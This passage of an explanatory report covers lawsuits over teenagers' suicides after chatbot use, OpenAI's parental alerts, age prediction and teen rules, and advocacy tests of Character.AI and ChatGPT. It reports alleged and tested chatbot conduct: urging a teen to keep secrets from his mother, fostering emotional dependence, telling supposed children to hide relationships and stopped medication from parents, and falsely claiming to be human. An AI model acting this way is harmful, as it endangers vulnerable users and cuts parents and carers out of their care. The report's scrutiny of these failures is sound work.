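Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was built to work. The Decoder reports that the family also accuses the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

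### How 100 referrals and a few harmful replies can both be true

The family's lawyers say OpenAI's own moderation system flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm content. If 100 of these each drew a reply that directed him to help, the other 277 did not. ChatGPT could easily have sent those 100 replies as well as the three about the mark, his mother and his wish to be found.

This is only an illustration. The 377 flagged messages may include some of ChatGPT's own, and the system rated only 181 of them above 50% confidence. Some referrals may have been replies to messages it didn't flag. A single reply could also have both given Adam a crisis line and discouraged him from talking to his mother.

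The two sides disagree less than their public statements suggest about whether ChatGPT pointed Adam to help. The family's lawyers accept that it sometimes added crisis resources and answered his most explicit messages with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help". They object that it then continued the conversation, and that it often gave no warning.

In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT might point users to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but give an answer that breaks its safeguards "after many messages over a long period of time", Information Age reports. The complaint cites a test of how GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions, in which it scored 100% on single prompts but 73.5% in longer conversations. The test didn't cover advice about families, and the longer conversations may have contained harder requests. The family's lawyers accept that safeguards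 weaken in long chats, but call the issue a distraction from OpenAI's decision to drop its refusal rule.

OpenAI's total also combines hotline referrals with suggestions to talk to someone Adam knew. A hotline number could have saved his life, but his parents wouldn't have learned anything from it. To judge the accusation of secrecy, a court would need to know how many of the 100 replies suggested a parent or another adult he knew, and how many came after 24 March, when he was trying to get his mother to notice.

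### The Lacey and Habib suits

Two other suits against OpenAI concern teenagers who died by suicide. Cedric Lacey filed one in November 2025 over the death of his 17-year-old son, Amaurie. In a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), his lawyers allege that ChatGPT caused delusions and suicidal thoughts, and that its constant availability could supplant human relationships. Their summary of the case doesn't allege that ChatGPT told Amaurie to keep anything from his parents.

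Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, sued OpenAI after his 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents him, says ChatGPT, unprompted, drew Mathias into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Habib told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The suit also alleges that when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services.

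None of these accounts mentions Mathias being advised to hide anything from his family. The lawyers stress that he had no history of family problems, and his father says the family thought he was completely safe. If the allegations are true, a chatbot can do serious harm without turning a child against his parents, and the parents may have even less warning.

### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

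The proceeding that joined *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI is called JCCP 5431. Judge Stephen Murphy's order of 3 February 2026 covers 12 cases. He left out a thirteenth because he had no evidence that its lawyers had given proper notice, and this omission probably explains the Daily Journal's higher count. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it. Their suit, the oldest of the 12, was paused with the others until the group had a trial judge. During the pause, nobody could file motions to force the other side to hand over records.

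By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). As in *Garcia*, the two sides were arguing over whether the chatbot is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, but the negligence claims could survive that defence. The families say it is a product, and that OpenAI made it defective by choosing to favour emotional intimacy over safety. There appears to be no ruling yet on that question, and no public trial date for *Raine*.

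## What did the companies change, and would it bring a parent in?

ChatGPT can now alert a parent when a teenager seems to be at serious risk of self-harm, but only if the two have linked their accounts. OpenAI has also written new rules on what ChatGPT should tell teenagers about confiding in adults. If the model follows them, these rules could help teenagers whose parents have never heard of parental controls. Character.AI sent some parents a weekly summary of their child's use, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters.

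### How a parent gets an alert from ChatGPT

OpenAI promised parental controls in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, the same month the Raines sued. It also said it was exploring a way for teenagers, with their parents' oversight, to name a trusted emergency contact. A week later, it added distress alerts to the plan in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent.

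The controls OpenAI launched on 29 September were narrower, because alerts go only to parents with linked accounts. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI said it was still working out when to involve the police or emergency services.

According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, from late October 2026, either a parent or a teenager can send an invitation to link their accounts, and the other has to accept it. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so if the parents live apart, one of them gets no alerts. The linked parent can block ChatGPT at certain hours, turn off features such as memory and voice, and adjust a filter for sensitive content, but can't read the conversations. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does so, ChatGPT notifies the parent, and the alerts stop.

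Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. When OpenAI's software detects possible self-harm, trained reviewers look at the case. If they find a serious concern, the parent gets an alert by email, text message or phone notification. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and may list sources of support, but it doesn't quote the chat, and OpenAI's support staff won't supply a transcript. OpenAI has since added alerts for signs of eating disorders and for accounts that it shuts down over violence.

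With an alert like this in March 2025, Adam Raine's mother might have learned what he was trying to get her to see. But she would have had to know about the feature, and Adam would have had to accept the link. Many parents don't know that their teenager uses a chatbot, let alone that the feature exists. Robbie Torney told the Senate in *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) that about 7 in 10 teenagers use AI chatbots, while only 37% of their parents know. Torney runs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families.

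OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) but did not say how many accounts were linked. Without that number, readers cannot tell what share of American teenagers the alerts could reach.

### What ChatGPT is now supposed to tell teenagers

Training the model to encourage disclosure doesn't require parents to do anything. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), ChatGPT should encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, and take extra care with "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior". Fox News reports that the model should also avoid advice that helps teenagers hide risky behaviour from caregivers, even if they frame the request as fiction.

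This is very close to what the Raines' lawyers say ChatGPT did when it advised Adam about the mark. In August 2026 OpenAI added rules that address another part of their complaint. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says ChatGPT shouldn't encourage emotional dependence in under-18s or imply that it has feelings. The line "You're not invisible to me" would be hard to reconcile with those rules.

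The new rules are clearer than the ones in force when Adam died, but ChatGPT's alleged advice about the mark broke the old rules too. So the wording matters less than how reliably the model follows it. OpenAI says it now publishes tests of how its models handle sensitive requests from under-18s. The areas it lists include self-harm, eating disorders and violence, but not secrecy from parents.

OpenAI has also changed its models. When it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the model gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. That is an improvement, but up to three-quarters of the poor responses could remain. The following month, OpenAI said it would start sending some sensitive chats to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. In its tests, these models followed safety rules more consistently.

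### Estimating a user's age

These protections depend on OpenAI identifying which users are teenagers. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was in the early stages of rolling out software that estimates users' ages. The estimate is based on how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT is supposed to treat the user as under 18.

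ChatGPT's age estimate can override a false date of birth, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI concedes that the method isn't perfect but gives no error rate in that document. For a family, the important error is mistaking a teenager for an adult, which the teenager has no reason to complain about.

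Moving an account into the teenage version doesn't inform a parent. ChatGPT notifies the account holder, and a parent receives alerts only if their account is linked to the teenager's.

### A 16-year-old who wants his family to notice

Suppose a 16-year-old mentions thoughts of suicide to ChatGPT and later in the same chat writes, "I want my family to see how bad things are."

If his account is linked to his mother's, ChatGPT should encourage him to tell her or another adult he trusts. OpenAI's software may also pass the chat to a reviewer. If the reviewer sees a serious concern, his mother learns that it involves self-harm, but not that he wanted her to notice, which might have changed how she approached him. OpenAI advises her to check in with him, ask about his immediate safety and listen without judgment.

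If his account isn't linked to a parent's, ChatGPT should still give him the same encouragement, but OpenAI describes no alert that would reach his parents. Whether the chat brings them in then depends on ChatGPT's reply and how he responds to it. If ChatGPT tells him to keep this between the two of them, as it allegedly told Adam he could, no other system would alert them.

The third possibility is that he gave an adult's date of birth when he signed up. If the age software catches this, he gets the teenage rules, but his parents still get no alert. If it doesn't, he gets the adult rules. ChatGPT can also mistake a teenager with a linked account for an adult. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT classifies a linked teenager as 18 or over, it notifies both the teenager and the parent, removes the controls and stops the alerts. If this happens before he turns 18, the parent has to rely on him to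 prove his age and restore the protections.

He also can't use Trusted Contact, the feature that might suit him best, because it is only for users aged 18 and over. OpenAI launched it in May 2026, nine months after raising the idea of a trusted contact for teenagers. It lets a user choose an adult for OpenAI to alert. When the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start the conversation. Reviewers aim to look at each case in under an hour, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

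### What Character.AI offered parents before it shut minors out

Character.AI introduced a separate model for under-18s in December 2024, with limits on what teenagers could write and what its characters could reply. In March 2025 it added a weekly email to parents. The email listed the time a teenager spent on the platform, their top characters and the time spent with each, according to ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), but it did not include what the teenager or the characters had said.

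The teenager had to add the parent's email address, and account setup didn't include the option to do so. J.F., the Texan boy whose parents didn't know he had the app, would have had to tell them about the app himself. If he had, they might have seen the chatbot's name, Shonie, and a number of hours, but nothing to show that it had talked to him about self-harm.

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, removing the setting where most of the alleged conversations took place. This is a stronger measure than an activity summary and doesn't require a parent to act. But the company has to identify which users are minors, and ParentsTogether Action had found in August that it didn't verify anyone's age. The ban also gives parents no information about earlier conversations.

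Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. After a buyer won the platform at auction in early December, subject to court approval, the company said that under-18s' accounts and data would not transfer.

### Tests with accounts that posed as teenagers

The advocacy group ParentsTogether Action and the child safety campaign Heat Initiative ran the test most directly relevant to secrecy. Adult researchers created Character.AI accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15 and chose ten popular characters for each. They told every character the child's age within five minutes. They chatted with each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes, then talked longer with the 26 that offered ideas and asked questions.

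In about 50 hours, the researchers counted 669 harmful replies. They classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or harm to self or others, 58 as mental health risks and 44 as racism or hate speech. The researchers had registered the accounts to minors, so the replies should have come from the model for under-18s, though the group doesn't identify a version.

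Several characters told the supposed children to hide romantic or sexual relationships from their parents. One told a 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking her antidepressants. Some said nobody else would understand their special relationship with the child. Others insisted they were human and cast doubt on adults who said otherwise.

The test produced direct advice to hide things, which the messages quoted in *Garcia* and the Texas suit don't contain. Another advantage over the lawsuits is that the group published full transcripts. But the headline rate of one harmful reply every five minutes probably overstates what an ordinary user would see, since the researchers dropped the dullest characters and sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves. Secrecy isn't one of the five categories, so the total doesn't show how often characters advised it. The examples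 concern relationships and medication, so they don't show a character telling a child to hide suicidal thoughts, though they make it more believable that one would.

Common Sense Media found in *AI Companions Decoded* that users could easily get around Character.AI's restrictions for teenagers. In October 2025, it tested ChatGPT, including GPT-5, and found that distress alerts "frequently arrived over 24 hours later" (Common Sense Media, 2025). It didn't say how many alerts it had triggered, so it is hard to know how common the delay was, but a day is far too long for a teenager in immediate danger. The finding is somewhat more credible because Common Sense Media had advised OpenAI on the controls, and Torney had called them "a good starting point".

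A month later, Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford Medicine laboratory reported on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, without giving model versions. They used teenage test accounts where the companies offered them. The chatbots did better with single, explicit messages than in long conversations, where they often missed signs of illness or gave general advice when they should have urgently referred the user to professional help. In the lawsuits' terms, this is a failure to urge disclosure. The published findings include no cases of a chatbot advising users to keep secrets from their parents.

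According to Education Week (2025), Meta replied that the researchers had tested its chatbot before important updates. Another company objected that the researchers had ignored safeguards such as crisis hotlines and notifications to parents. This objection is reasonable for an obvious crisis, when an alert might make up for a poor reply, but it is less persuasive for the subtler signs the researchers were testing, because alerts are meant for serious cases.

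Common Sense Media had not yet tested OpenAI's teenage version of ChatGPT when it launched in August 2026. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and the paediatrician Jenny Radesky asked how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took and how often the system missed a case. They warned that unreliable alerts could give parents a false sense of safety.

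### Should a company alert parents automatically?

Some teenagers are in danger from a parent. An alert about self-harm could lead a violent father to punish his daughter, or reveal to him that she has been talking about what happens at home. Some of the teenagers in the Ontario study who told outsiders instead of relatives may also have had good reasons, even if less extreme ones.

False alarms are another problem. If 100 of 100,000 linked teenagers were at serious risk, and the software caught 90 of them but also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would produce 999 false alarms, or about 11 for every real case it caught. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why OpenAI has people check cases before it contacts a parent, even though checking takes time. OpenAI accepts that some false alarms will still get through and argues that it is "better to act and alert a parent" than to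 stay silent.

Teenagers who expect an alert may also stop talking to ChatGPT, or move to a chatbot without alerts. Nobody appears to have measured how many would. They would lose more if ChatGPT was giving them good advice than if it was encouraging them to keep quiet.

Therapists have long faced the same conflict. They generally promise adolescents privacy but explain at the start that they will break it if there is a serious risk of harm. California lets many minors aged 12 and over consent to counselling themselves. The professional must then involve a parent unless, after consulting the minor, they decide this would be inappropriate. These practices support telling someone when a teenager's life may be at risk. But a therapist, unlike OpenAI's reviewers, can ask a girl whether it is safe to call her father.

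Linking accounts requires the teenager's consent, so a teenager with an abusive parent can refuse the invitation, and the alert to parents doesn't include the chat. But a teenager determined to hide suicidal thoughts from loving parents can refuse too. Altman's original promise to contact parents would have covered more of these teenagers, but it would also have meant contacting adults OpenAI knew almost nothing about.

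Letting teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would avoid part of this dilemma. OpenAI already offers adult users something similar, and warns them before it sends the alert. A teenager who has chosen the person and been warned about the alert seems less likely to feel betrayed. The choice would still need some check, because a teenager could name an adult who is exploiting them.

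### What the law requires and what the states allege

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026, doesn't require companies to notify parents. It requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. If a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that they aren't talking to a human. Families can sue over violations that injure them.

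From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Like OpenAI's count for Adam Raine, these figures won't show whether the chatbot suggested telling a parent.

The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 focus on what the company told the public. They allege that it made unfounded safety claims, and their suits emphasise, to varying degrees, its claims to parents, Bernard and Hendrix report. The states say the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app were part of a false appearance of safety, and that some of its safeguards are easy to get around. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to identify which users were children.

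To show that OpenAI misled parents, a state can compare the company's public claims with how ChatGPT behaved. It may not need to prove why any particular teenager stayed silent, which is one of the hardest problems in the families' suits. Parents also rely on such claims when they decide how closely to supervise an app, as J.F.'s parents did with age ratings.
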